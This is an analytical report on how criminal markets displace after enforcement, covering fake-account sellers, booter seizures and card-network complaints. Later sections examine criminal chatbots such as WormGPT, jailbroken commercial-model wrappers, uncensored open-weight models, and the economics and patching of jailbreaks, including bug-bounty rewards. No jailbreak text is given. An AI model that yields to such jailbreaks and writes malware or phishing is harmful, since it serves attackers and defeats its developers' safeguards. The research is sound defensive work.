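Platforms can also try to put sellers out of business by seizing their websites, cutting off their payments or helping police arrest them. Microsoft seized the websites of a group it calls Storm-1152, which it accused of creating about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. Microsoft reported a steep fall in the group's output but not where the customers went. Researchers have measured displacement much better in two other markets, counterfeit goods and websites that carry out cyberattacks for a fee. Neither market exists to evade platform rules, so both are only comparisons.

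### Storm-1152

Storm-1152 sold Outlook and Hotmail accounts and ran a CAPTCHA-solving service. According to Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud*, the group first sold tools that helped customers register accounts themselves. When the group sensed that Microsoft was detecting this, it began making accounts to sell. The group's customers included ransomware gangs. In March 2023 a large corporate customer of Microsoft found that fake accounts were claiming its free trials and stopped accepting new sign-ups from any Outlook or Hotmail address.

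That December a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft to seize the group's American infrastructure. Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime* lists targets including an account shop, three CAPTCHA sites and the social media pages that advertised them. Microsoft had made test purchases and identified three people in Vietnam, whom it referred to US law enforcement. The judge's order cited trademark law and a law against organised crime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Wins Takedown Court Order for Phony Account Seller* (2023). This was a civil case, so Microsoft did not have to wait for an arrest.

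Microsoft says sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately afterwards, which roughly matches the share of sign-ups that it and its partners had identified as abusive. If both figures are right, nearly all fake registration stopped for a time, including by other sellers. Microsoft does not say how long the drop lasted.

The group announced a new CAPTCHA site on 29 January 2024, less than seven weeks after the seizure became public. Microsoft seized that site too in July. CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services* reports that the group made about a million Microsoft accounts per week until the first seizure, then about a million in total before the second. Its weekly output fell 97%, to roughly 30,000 accounts.

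At a million accounts a week, the group would have needed more than 14 years to make the total of 750 million. Either it had once worked much faster, or Microsoft counted the total differently.

In a court filing, a Microsoft investigator said the rebuilt service had "far fewer customers". Some of the lost customers may have gone to competitors, since another investigator told CyberScoop that various groups in the region offered similar services. Microsoft did not report what happened to those groups' sales.

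The group also seems to have changed its methods. Arkose Labs, which supplies Microsoft's CAPTCHAs, said the group used AI more to imitate human behaviour after the first seizure and tried to recruit AI engineers, including professors. If so, the seizure probably raised the group's costs, though Arkose, like other security vendors, has a commercial interest in making such claims.

Microsoft still uses court seizures. In September 2025 it obtained an order to seize 338 domains belonging to a phishing service, according to its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, and it has also sued over stolen access to its AI services.

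Outlook and Hotmail accounts were still on sale when DomainTools surveyed eleven account shops in August 2026. The Vietnamese-language shop that sold ChatGPT and Gemini accounts also offered them, along with accounts for Grok and the coding tool Cursor. It accepted bulk orders placed by software and offered support around the clock. No evidence connects it to Storm-1152. Another shop charged $30–70 for Amazon cloud accounts and claimed to have sold more than 2,500.

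DomainTools says the trade has kept growing since December 2024 and partly blames the platforms, arguing that their product teams resist stricter checks because fake accounts make user growth look better. Microsoft may have had different incentives in 2023, because one of its own customers was turning away genuine Outlook users.

### Counterfeit goods and the card networks

An online shop that takes cards needs a merchant account at a bank. The bank has to cover refunds if the shop disappears, so banks that accept risky shops commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90–180 days. A shop can replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but if it loses its bank, it may forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars and need weeks to find another.

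In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners took advantage of this. An investigator bought something from a shop, and the card issuer's records identified the shop's bank and merchant account. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the shop as a customer. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told KrebsOnSecurity (2012) that the process required no judge or police officer.

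Over two years the researchers completed 429 purchases from 40 businesses selling pharmaceuticals or counterfeit software. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints by brand owners. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. The researchers then checked how their next purchases from the same businesses went through:

| Next purchase after a merchant account went out of use | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
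|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a seller to change banks, which could cost the seller more than $1 million in withheld revenue. But they barely changed the share of sellers who stopped taking cards altogether. For pharmaceuticals, that share was lower after complaints, at 13% compared with 18%. For software, it was 38% compared with 18%, although only 16 software accounts had received complaints.

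The software campaign probably worked better because one large manufacturer pursued every seller, and then every new account that a seller opened. Banks had little reason to take on customers who would bring another complaint within weeks. Several sellers announced that they were closing. A member of a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for this software, wrote, "All OEM affiliate programs have closed." That was an exaggeration, since two sellers kept their banks by removing the manufacturer's products, which worked because only a brand's owner could complain about it. One of the sellers' banks was also affected by an unrelated banking crisis that month, so complaints may not explain all the disruption.

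To stay in business, some pharmaceutical sellers replaced branded drugs with generic versions. Many had their sales recorded as cosmetics or groceries, and the share of mislabelled transactions rose from about 10% in 2010 to nearly 70% in 2012.

Other sellers started asking customers for photo ID, partly to keep out investigators. One person who advertised for such a shop complained that only about 10% of orders were going through, because customers cancelled when they heard about the requirement. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how payment processors later built their own filters and shared blacklists to catch test purchases.

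### Seizing attack-for-hire websites

Booters are websites that knock a target offline by flooding it with internet traffic. They typically charge $10–20 a month, and many customers are young people who want to disconnect an opponent in an online game. Researchers can count the attacks without the sellers' cooperation, so they can measure the whole market instead of one seller's output.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), used two sources. The first was a network of decoy servers that booters tried to use in attacks, which recorded who the victims were. The second was the running totals of attacks that booters published to attract customers. The researchers modelled weekly attacks on the decoy data from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for long-term growth and school holidays:

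log(expected attacks) = trend + season + β

Here β applies only to weeks when attacks were unusually low, and the percentage change in attacks is e^β − 1. For the weeks after an FBI operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, so attacks fell by about 32%. Multiplying each fall by the number of weeks it lasted gives a rough measure of how many weeks' worth of normal attacks were prevented.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
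|---|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| A British court sentences a man over vDOS, a large booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| A US court sentences a creator of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
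| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The researchers looked for falls in attacks first and then matched them to events, so some matches could be coincidences. Differences between countries make a real effect more likely. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in several Western countries but not significantly in Russia. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, presumably in revenge.

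When police seized only Webstresser, customers could easily switch to another booter. The forum closure and the FBI operation removed many sellers or advertisements at once, which made it harder to find a service that worked. Some small booters could not handle the customers who found them. The FBI operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third eventually held about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

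Police carried out a larger operation in December 2022, seizing about half of all working booters, and a smaller one in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the effects of both using two networks of decoy servers, alerts from a network security company and the booters' own totals.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
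| Booters that returned under a new domain | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks | 20–40% | No clear effect |
| Duration | At most about six weeks | – |

Even the first result may be too high. Attacks often decrease around Christmas, and two of the four sources showed a significant decrease in December 2021, when there were no seizures.

The booters that returned after the first operation received 80–90% fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks across the market recovered completely. Much of the recovery came from new, smaller booters. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both operations.

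Other sellers may likewise have picked up Storm-1152's customers when its output fell 97%. The 60% fall in all Microsoft sign-ups is better evidence that the trade shrank, but nobody outside Microsoft can tell how long that fall lasted.

The second operation may have failed because it mostly targeted operators who had experience of rebuilding. Nine of its 11 targets had come back after the first seizure. About half of the booters in the first operation never returned, and two of their operators advertised their source code or looked for freelance programming work.

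### Arrests, sentences and warnings

Court sentences had no consistent effect. Two of the falls measured by Collier and colleagues coincided with sentencings, though other police action may have contributed to the one around the time of the Mirai case. There was no significant fall when a British booter operator received a two-year sentence in April 2017. Sentencings did not lead more booters to close, so any effect was probably on customers.

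Arrests are harder to judge because police often combine them with seizures. Vu and colleagues report seven arrests with the December 2022 operation and none with the May 2023 one, which might be another reason the first had more effect. An arrest at least stops the operator from reopening the next day.

Britain's National Crime Agency also tried warning potential customers. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on the UK grew throughout 2017 but stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on the US grew faster than before. The US is a reasonable comparison because booter users there share many online communities with those in the UK. Attacks also fell after the vDOS sentencing in Britain, just before the adverts began, but that fall lasted only three weeks.

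The campaign cost a few thousand pounds, and its apparent effect disappeared soon after it ended. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results. Collier and colleagues think the British adverts discouraged newcomers who had believed that booters were more or less legal. People who buy hijacked accounts by the thousand are probably less likely to think that what they are doing is legal.

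Before the December 2022 seizures, the agency also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. They received about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest fell quickly after peaking in late December. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains that the fake sites were also meant to make customers wonder whether any new booter belonged to the police, which would make the trade more of a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones.

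### Costs and substitutes

| Intervention | Cost to the defender | Measured effect | Sellers' easiest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing Storm-1152's websites | A long investigation and two court actions | 97% less output from the group over about seven months | A new website within seven weeks |
| Complaints to card networks | Tens of dollars per test purchase, plus staff time | Most accounts closed within 30 days | Another bank, or a false description of the goods |
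| Closing a forum's booter section | A phone call from the FBI | 30% fewer attacks for 13 weeks | Chat channels and a new forum |
| Seizing many booters at once | Police work in several countries | 20–40% fewer attacks for six to ten weeks | A new domain, often within a day |
| Warning adverts | A few thousand pounds | No growth in attacks on the UK for about six months | None needed once the adverts stop |

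The interventions that took fewer resources relied on businesses that sellers or their customers needed, such as banks, a popular forum and a search engine. The phone call to the forum's owner was unusually effective for so little effort, but the owner may have been more willing to listen after a Mirai attack disrupted Twitter and Netflix the week before.

Domain seizures were expensive for the police, but sellers could replace a domain for a few dollars. Police would have to repeat the seizures every few weeks to keep attacks down, and the May 2023 operation suggests that each repeat may achieve less. The raid on the SIMCARTEL phone-number business also took equipment and SIM cards, which cost more to replace than a domain, but the raid's effect on the trade is unknown.

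Losing a bank's services hurt sellers because a new merchant account took weeks to arrange and a closed one could cost them a large deposit. McCoy and colleagues concluded that complaints worked best when brand owners covered the whole market and kept filing them. Scattered account closures only raised sellers' costs.

### How cryptocurrency weakens payment bans

Booters also faced a payment ban in 2015. Researchers posed as customers to identify the PayPal accounts of almost a dozen services, and PayPal then seized the accounts and their balances, according to PYMNTS. Revenue at vDOS, which had been rising, fell from over $42,000 a month to just over $20,000 by the last full month in its leaked records. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, puts its earnings over two years at more than $597,000.

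Collier and colleagues note that only 11% of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, although it was already available. New customers and other means of payment presumably brought in much of the remaining revenue, and vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators. Counterfeit software sellers had tried Bitcoin a few years earlier without success. The ban worked in both markets because few customers were willing to pay in an unfamiliar way.

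That assumption is less safe now. The Vietnamese-language shop in DomainTools' survey takes payments in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, with a minimum of about one dollar. If a buyer sends it directly to the seller, there is no merchant bank for a brand owner to complain to and no bank deposit for the seller to lose.

A payment ban should do most harm to sellers with many casual customers. Somebody who wants one packet of pills may give up if a shop won't take cards, but a spammer who buys accounts every week only has to learn to use cryptocurrency once. Customers who switch to cryptocurrency can't dispute a payment as they could with a card, so they lose more when a seller cheats them.

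A seller who accepts cryptocurrency may still depend on a payment company. Storm-1152 accepted it through PayPal, according to Arkose Labs, so PayPal could have closed the seller's account. But some of the shops DomainTools surveyed also advertised ready-made PayPal accounts, and one sold accounts with the card processor Stripe.

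## Criminal chatbots from WormGPT to the resellers of 2026

Most sellers of criminal chatbots offer wrappers on models that they rent from an AI company or download for free, whereas sellers of fake accounts usually have to make the accounts themselves. The chatbots appeared on hacking forums in 2023, and their sellers promised that they would never refuse to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites.

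### WormGPT

The best-known criminal chatbot was WormGPT, built by a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model. The programmer claimed to have trained the model further on malware.

A WormGPT subscription cost €109 a month. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) traced two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used and found 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The average payment was about $340, nearly three months' subscription, so some customers probably bought longer plans. The total comes to about $16,000 a month, although the seller may have had other addresses. In 2017, the largest like-trading network on Instagram earned about 55 times as much per month.

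Some customers may have paid for nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for access and never received it, and forum users complained of the same thing.

In August 2023, WormGPT's creator told Krebs on Security that the service was becoming "a more controlled environment" because customers were trying to use it for ransomware and phishing. WormGPT then closed, citing media attention. Bad publicity had also helped to shut down Devumi, which sold social media followers. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market review by the security company Rapid7, dates WormGPT's closure to August. If that is right, the customers who paid in September bought a service that had already closed. WormGPT's shop was still online in June 2024.

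### What the other sellers delivered

Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 advertised malicious chatbots. These 25 listings came from 11 sellers and offered 14 services, at prices from $0.78 for 50 messages to $199 a month. The number of such listings rose from two to 12 in July and August 2023, while WormGPT was in the news. The researchers also found 198 free chatbots with criminal purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on someone else's model.

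The team obtained nine of the paid services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. In three of its ten purchases, the seller took the money and delivered nothing. Those three sellers offered monthly subscriptions at €90, €109 and $199. A fourth seller became suspicious when the researchers asked how well the product worked, and refused to sell.

The researchers then sent each of the nine services 31 requests for malware, phishing emails or scam websites, three times each. The table shows how often a request for malware produced code that compiled and evaded antivirus scanners.

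| Price | What the service relied on | Undetected code that compiled | Working in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model | 67% | No |
| $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 63% | No |
| $10 | Davinci-003 | 52% | No |
| $150 | Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model | 52% | No |
| 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 22% | Yes |
| $10 for 100 messages | An open-weight model based on Llama 2 | 21% | Yes |
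| $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 19% | No |
| 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts | 11% | Yes |
| $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | Yes |

Price did not predict quality. One of the best services cost 78 cents, while one of the worst cost $120. Three services built on the same model scored 67%, 19% and 5%, so the seller's own work evidently affected the results.

Even the best results were modest. None of the programs the chatbots wrote to exploit two software vulnerabilities worked. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. They also suspected more than a third of the genuine emails, and the survey hid senders' addresses, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well people spot phishing in real inboxes. The comparison still suggests that ordinary criminals were writing more convincing emails than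 these chatbots in 2023.

Antivirus scanners missed most of the code that compiled, possibly because of a weakness in the test. Palo Alto Networks, which sells detection software, later found that most AI-written malware was easy to detect, according to CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*.

### Why services disappeared

Only four of the nine services still worked in March 2024. Two had lost their websites, and three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the Davinci models on 4 January 2024. The retirement affected every customer who used those models, and there is no sign that OpenAI was targeting criminals.

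The five services that stopped included the four that had been best at writing malware. Of those still running, the best had produced usable code for only 22% of requests. Nine services are too few to rule out coincidence, but three of the four had depended on the retired models. Their sellers could have moved to newer models, a form of method displacement, but none of the three had managed it two months later.

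Somebody counting advertisements would have missed all this, because 24 of the 25 listings were still online that March.

The free chatbots lasted longer. Lin and colleagues reported the ones on FlowGPT to the platform in October 2023 and did the same on Poe in November. By March 2024, 86% of those on FlowGPT and 70% of those on Poe were still available. Poe had asked for a list of names, and FlowGPT had not replied. The researchers could not tell whether their reports had caused any of the removals. One paid seller kept a demonstration on Poe from July 2023 until at least March 2024, in breach of Poe's rules. Poe could have deleted it, which is far easier than raiding a SIM farm or seizing a website.

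Free criminal chatbots may have mattered more than paid ones. On FlowGPT, the average malicious chatbot had about 10,600 uses, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones.

### Copies, subscriptions and free trials

Most information about later services comes from security companies. Again, their claims about the whole market need more caution than their examinations of particular products.

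Other sellers soon took over the WormGPT name. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found two such chatbots on a hacking forum, according to The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*. One ran on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's xAI, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In September 2025 another seller began advertising WormGPT 4, with a free trial and a Telegram channel that attracted 571 subscribers.

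In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a Trend Micro report, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote that the market had settled around a handful of lasting sellers by the end of 2025. Six months later, Rapid7 still considered it unstable, with many "scam-of-the-month" services that changed their names to avoid takedowns or escape a bad reputation. Both could be right if a few sellers last while many others come and go, but neither company published a count.

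A service with the same name as one that ended with the Davinci models is now offered on Russian-language Telegram channels, with three free queries for new users. Red Sky Alliance reports that the security company Trellix could not tell whether the new service runs its own model or wraps someone else's.

Prices for 2026 appear in ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* and Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8*. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a service that the security company Sophos found in August.

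| Service | Advertised price | Model underneath | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots with names such as WormGPT, 2025 | €60–100 a month or about €550 a year | Grok and Mixtral in two cases | The Record |
| WormGPT 4, late 2025 | $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life | Unknown | Unit 42 |
| A service that claims to run its own model, 2025 | $300 a month | Probably a Google model | Ciancaglini and Sancho |
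| Another WormGPT copy, 2026 | $15 or $50 a month | Unknown | ReliaQuest |
| A service with a public website, August 2026 | Free, or $12.99–99 a month | Grok | ThreatDown |
| A service advertised on a forum, August 2026 | From $8 a month after 50 free queries | Unknown | Paubox |
| The service Sophos found, 2026 | $35–75 a month on the forum, $22–47 on its website | Possibly Qwen, an open-weight model | Markovic |

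The cheapest plans now cost much less than in 2023, when monthly subscriptions were roughly $65–199. But the products being compared are different, and Rapid7 warns that prices change with takedowns, fraud and rebranding.

Free trials are probably worth more to a buyer than a discount, since they let the buyer judge quality before paying, but they don't protect against a seller who disappears next month. WormGPT 4's lifetime plan cost less than five monthly payments, which suggests that neither the seller nor the customers expected the service to last for years.

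### Ordinary models sold as criminal ones

Sellers often lie about which model they use. The seller of the $300 service claims to run an uncensored model on its own equipment, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found strong signs that the service passes requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. A customer who pays extra for privacy may therefore be sending evidence to a large company that keeps records.

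The seller of the service with the public website told forum users that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown found Grok listed as the main model in the website's code, and the chatbot also identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked. The code lists Anthropic's Claude too, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) notes that the chatbot's answers did not confirm this. Nobody knows how the seller obtained access, according to the same article, but some sellers use stolen keys.

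The same website advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Nobody has verified these numbers, but if they are accurate, users averaged only about eight messages each. The cheapest paid plan includes about 200 messages a month, so most of these people had probably only tried the free version.

The service Sophos found claims to have its own 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos thinks, with low confidence, that it uses Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sophos used the cheapest plan to request a simple program for controlling someone else's computer, and the chatbot supplied source code. The researchers did not run the code, so they confirmed only that the chatbot would provide it.

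Sellers on the dark web are passing off ordinary, safe models as special hacking AI and overcharging for them, according to Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from 1 December. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos says in Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* that scammers often target inexperienced would-be criminals. The operators of another website using the WormGPT name are looking for investors and say they have already raised more than $3 million from 147 of them. Ciancaglini and Sancho are suspicious of this claim.

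Experienced criminals seem harder to impress. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found that many forum users were sceptical when WormGPT and FraudGPT first went on sale, and Sophos' *AI in the underground* found that some still were in 2026.

### Cutting off a wrapper

A wrapper on a commercial model stops working if the AI company closes the seller's account. Vitaly Simonovich of Cato Networks told The Record that xAI could in principle recognise the instructions a seller adds to every request and revoke the seller's API key, though he expected the seller to return. Mistral cannot do this with Mixtral, because sellers can run the model on their own servers.

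ThreatDown argues that even the Grok service would be hard to shut down, because different companies provide its hosting, payments, web search and AI models, and each sees only part of the business. This seems a little pessimistic, since xAI alone could have disabled most of the service for a while by cutting off access to Grok. But the seller already sent some requests to Mistral and Llama models through an intermediary and could have moved the rest there. It is not known whether xAI closed the account.

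Switching models is less work than restocking fake Twitter accounts, which took sellers days or weeks after the 2013 purge. The customer may notice worse answers after the switch.

### Free models as an alternative

Somebody who wants malware or a phishing email needs only the answer, and can get it from an open-weight model on their own computer, where there is no account to suspend. A spammer banned from Twitter can't replace it with a private copy, because the spammer needs Twitter's users.

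In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. They started with a small set of known examples and traced which other models people had derived from them or trained on the same data. They checked 84 by hand, and all were uncensored. But the total includes general-purpose models that never had safeguards, such as the most popular one, with 19 million downloads.

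ThreatDown's *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime* (2026) used a narrower definition, counting only models whose names indicate that they don't refuse requests. After merging duplicates, the company found 6,644 such models, with more than 22 million downloads in the 30 days to 4 July 2026. It did not test whether the models refuse requests, and the download total can include repeat downloads by the same person.

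Most of these downloads may have nothing to do with hacking. Lin and colleagues traced 52 websites that used uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 a month.

Removing the models would be difficult. Hugging Face acted only when users reported one, and a third of the models in the 2025 study were already available on five other websites. Deleting a model also doesn't remove the copies people have downloaded.

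The 2025 study found 32 forum listings that mentioned uncensored models. Twenty promoted chatbots or other applications. In the rest, experienced users explained how to build a free replacement for products such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Buyers may therefore leave a paid chatbot even without enforcement, because they have learned how to replace it for free.

### How buyers choose

Nobody can measure how many people switch to models that run on their own computers. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that developers can't monitor these models, so the evidence is anecdotal.

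ReliaQuest found that forum users still wanted the best commercial models for difficult work, but were increasingly turning to open-weight models such as Qwen and Mistral. They accepted weaker answers for privacy, predictable behaviour and freedom from account bans. One Russian-speaking user complained that GPT models became more censored with each update. Cyberoo's *LLM attack workflows* describes another forum discussion, in which users compared models by reliability and by the cost of each useful answer.

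ReliaQuest's finding and Ciancaglini and Sancho's claim that criminal services still rely mainly on jailbroken commercial models can both be true, because ReliaQuest read discussions while Ciancaglini and Sancho examined products for sale. People who can run a free model have little reason to buy anything, so the paid market would consist mostly of wrappers around commercial models even if many criminals preferred open-weight ones.

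Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of AI logs that attackers had left behind, describes one Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a model to help find weaknesses in apps on Telegram. When it kept refusing, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. Most people in the logs didn't need to switch, because the first model eventually did what they asked. The logs came mainly from programs that use hosted models, so the study would have missed many people who use only open-weight ones.

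A free alternative limits what a wrapper's seller can charge:

highest monthly price = extra monthly value of the wrapper + cost of setting up a free model ÷ months of use

In an invented example, a buyer values the wrapper's better answers at an extra $15 a month and would otherwise spend an evening worth $40 setting up a free model. The buyer would pay up to $55 for one month, but only about $18 a month for a year, because the setup time is saved only once. The seller does best with customers who are in a hurry or can't set up a model themselves. If the commercial model starts refusing, the extra value disappears and the buyer has good reason to leave.

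### How far the free models trail

In December 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. The gap is wider for people with ordinary computers, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. They can rent a server instead of buying the hardware, but the server company can close their account, just as the provider of a hosted model can. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho thought no downloadable uncensored model was as powerful as the customised Google model they believed the $300 service used.

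In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. ThreatDown, which sells protection against cyberattacks, predicted in August that comparable models would reach criminal markets within about six months, or about ten months after Anthropic's announcement. Criminals might steal or jailbreak access to such a model instead of downloading one.

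ReliaQuest argues that imperfect safeguards are still useful if they push criminals towards weaker models. How useful they are depends on the task. A fraudster who wants a polite email in good English can use last year's model with almost no disadvantage. An older model may be a serious handicap for someone looking for unknown flaws in a bank's software, because defenders with the newer model can find and fix some of those flaws first.

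## What a jailbreak costs to find and what buyers pay for one

Many criminal chatbots depend on a jailbreak that the seller wrote or copied. A jailbreak is usually just text, which anyone who has it can copy for free. Buyers can't examine it before paying, because once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. The AI company can also block it after discovering it. Jailbreaks are therefore hard to sell on their own, but they can still be valuable. In July 2026, OpenAI was offering $50,000 for one.

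### Why sellers prefer subscriptions

The first buyer of a jailbreak can compete with the seller by reselling it. If the seller charges $100 for the text, the buyer can offer it for $50, and the next buyers can offer it for $25. So the seller has to recover the cost of finding it from the first few sales. Fake accounts are easier to sell because two buyers can't share one for long without interfering with each other.

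In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described the inspection problem for information in general. A seller can try to get round it by showing what the model answered, but such evidence is easy to fake or exaggerate. In June 2026 a researcher published what looked like successful jailbreaks of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that, according to Anthropic, some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only public information. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it could check its own records, and a buyer on a forum has no access to them.

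Companies can patch a jailbreak quickly when they want to. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported. Within about three weeks of the model's release, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, so patching has a downside for the company too. Work on a patch can also carry over to later models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

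Some old jailbreaks still work on new models, however. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for jailbreaks, claims in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that eleven already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the model's release. The claim helps to advertise the programme.

Using a jailbreak can also expose it. Suppose each user has a 1% chance per day of bringing it to the company's attention, and the company then patches it at once:

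expected life in days ≈ 1 ÷ (number of users × daily chance per user)

A jailbreak lasts about 100 days on average if one person uses it, but only about ten days if ten people do, so the total is about 100 days of use either way. If a day's use is worth $2, the jailbreak is worth about $200, and selling it to more people brings the money in sooner without increasing the total. Someone with a very profitable use for it should be willing to pay extra to be the only customer.

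A subscription avoids some of these problems. The seller keeps the jailbreak text on a server, so customers see only the model's answers and can't resell the jailbreak. They can judge the quality with a few free queries. When the jailbreak stops working, the seller can replace it.

Subscriptions also spread the cost among buyers. In an invented example, a jailbreak takes seven hours to find, the finder's time is worth $100 an hour, and the jailbreak works for a month. A single buyer would have to pay $700, but 50 subscribers could cover the cost with $14 each. But the seller has to pay for the model's use and maintain accounts that the AI company can ban.

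### Jailbreaks that circulate free

Sellers also compete with people who give jailbreaks away. *Do Anything Now* (Shen and colleagues, 2023), a study of jailbreaks posted online, found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord users asked others not to post the jailbreaks publicly, so that they would avoid detection and work for longer. An exclusive buyer would limit the number of users for the same reason.

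After September 2023, more of the jailbreaks appeared on websites. Shen and colleagues attributed this to people packaging a jailbreak with a model as a service and promoting it in online communities. The shift came shortly after the first paid criminal chatbots appeared, so free sharing and packaged services grew at the same time.

The free public site JailbreakChat collected jailbreaks from early 2023 until 2024. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), the site's operators briefly vetted each submission, and users then voted on whether it worked. Users could change their votes at any time, so a jailbreak that had stopped working could fall in the rankings. Visitors had better information about quality than many buyers of criminal chatbots, who had only the seller's claims. AI companies could use the same rankings to see which jailbreaks to patch first.

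In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models. It reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some successful jailbreaks used components already available for free on public forums and code-sharing sites. There seems to be no recent count of how many people use free jailbreaks and how many pay.

### What AI companies offer

AI companies also pay for jailbreaks through bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The largest rewards are for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. At the time, no technology company had a formal program for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

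Later offers appear in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* and in OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty*, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Most concern biological or chemical weapons.

| Programme | System tested | Top reward for a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | A safety system Anthropic had not yet released | $15,000 | Anthropic |
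| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated classifiers | $25,000 | Anthropic |
| 2025 | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 for all ten questions | OpenAI |
| August–September 2025 | GPT-5 | $25,000 for all ten questions | OpenAI |
| April–June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $25,000 for all five questions | OpenAI |
| From July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 | OpenAI |

In the two 2025 programmes, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several different jailbreaks. It offered $15,000 more for answering them all with a single jailbreak, which shows that the company was more worried about reusable jailbreaks.

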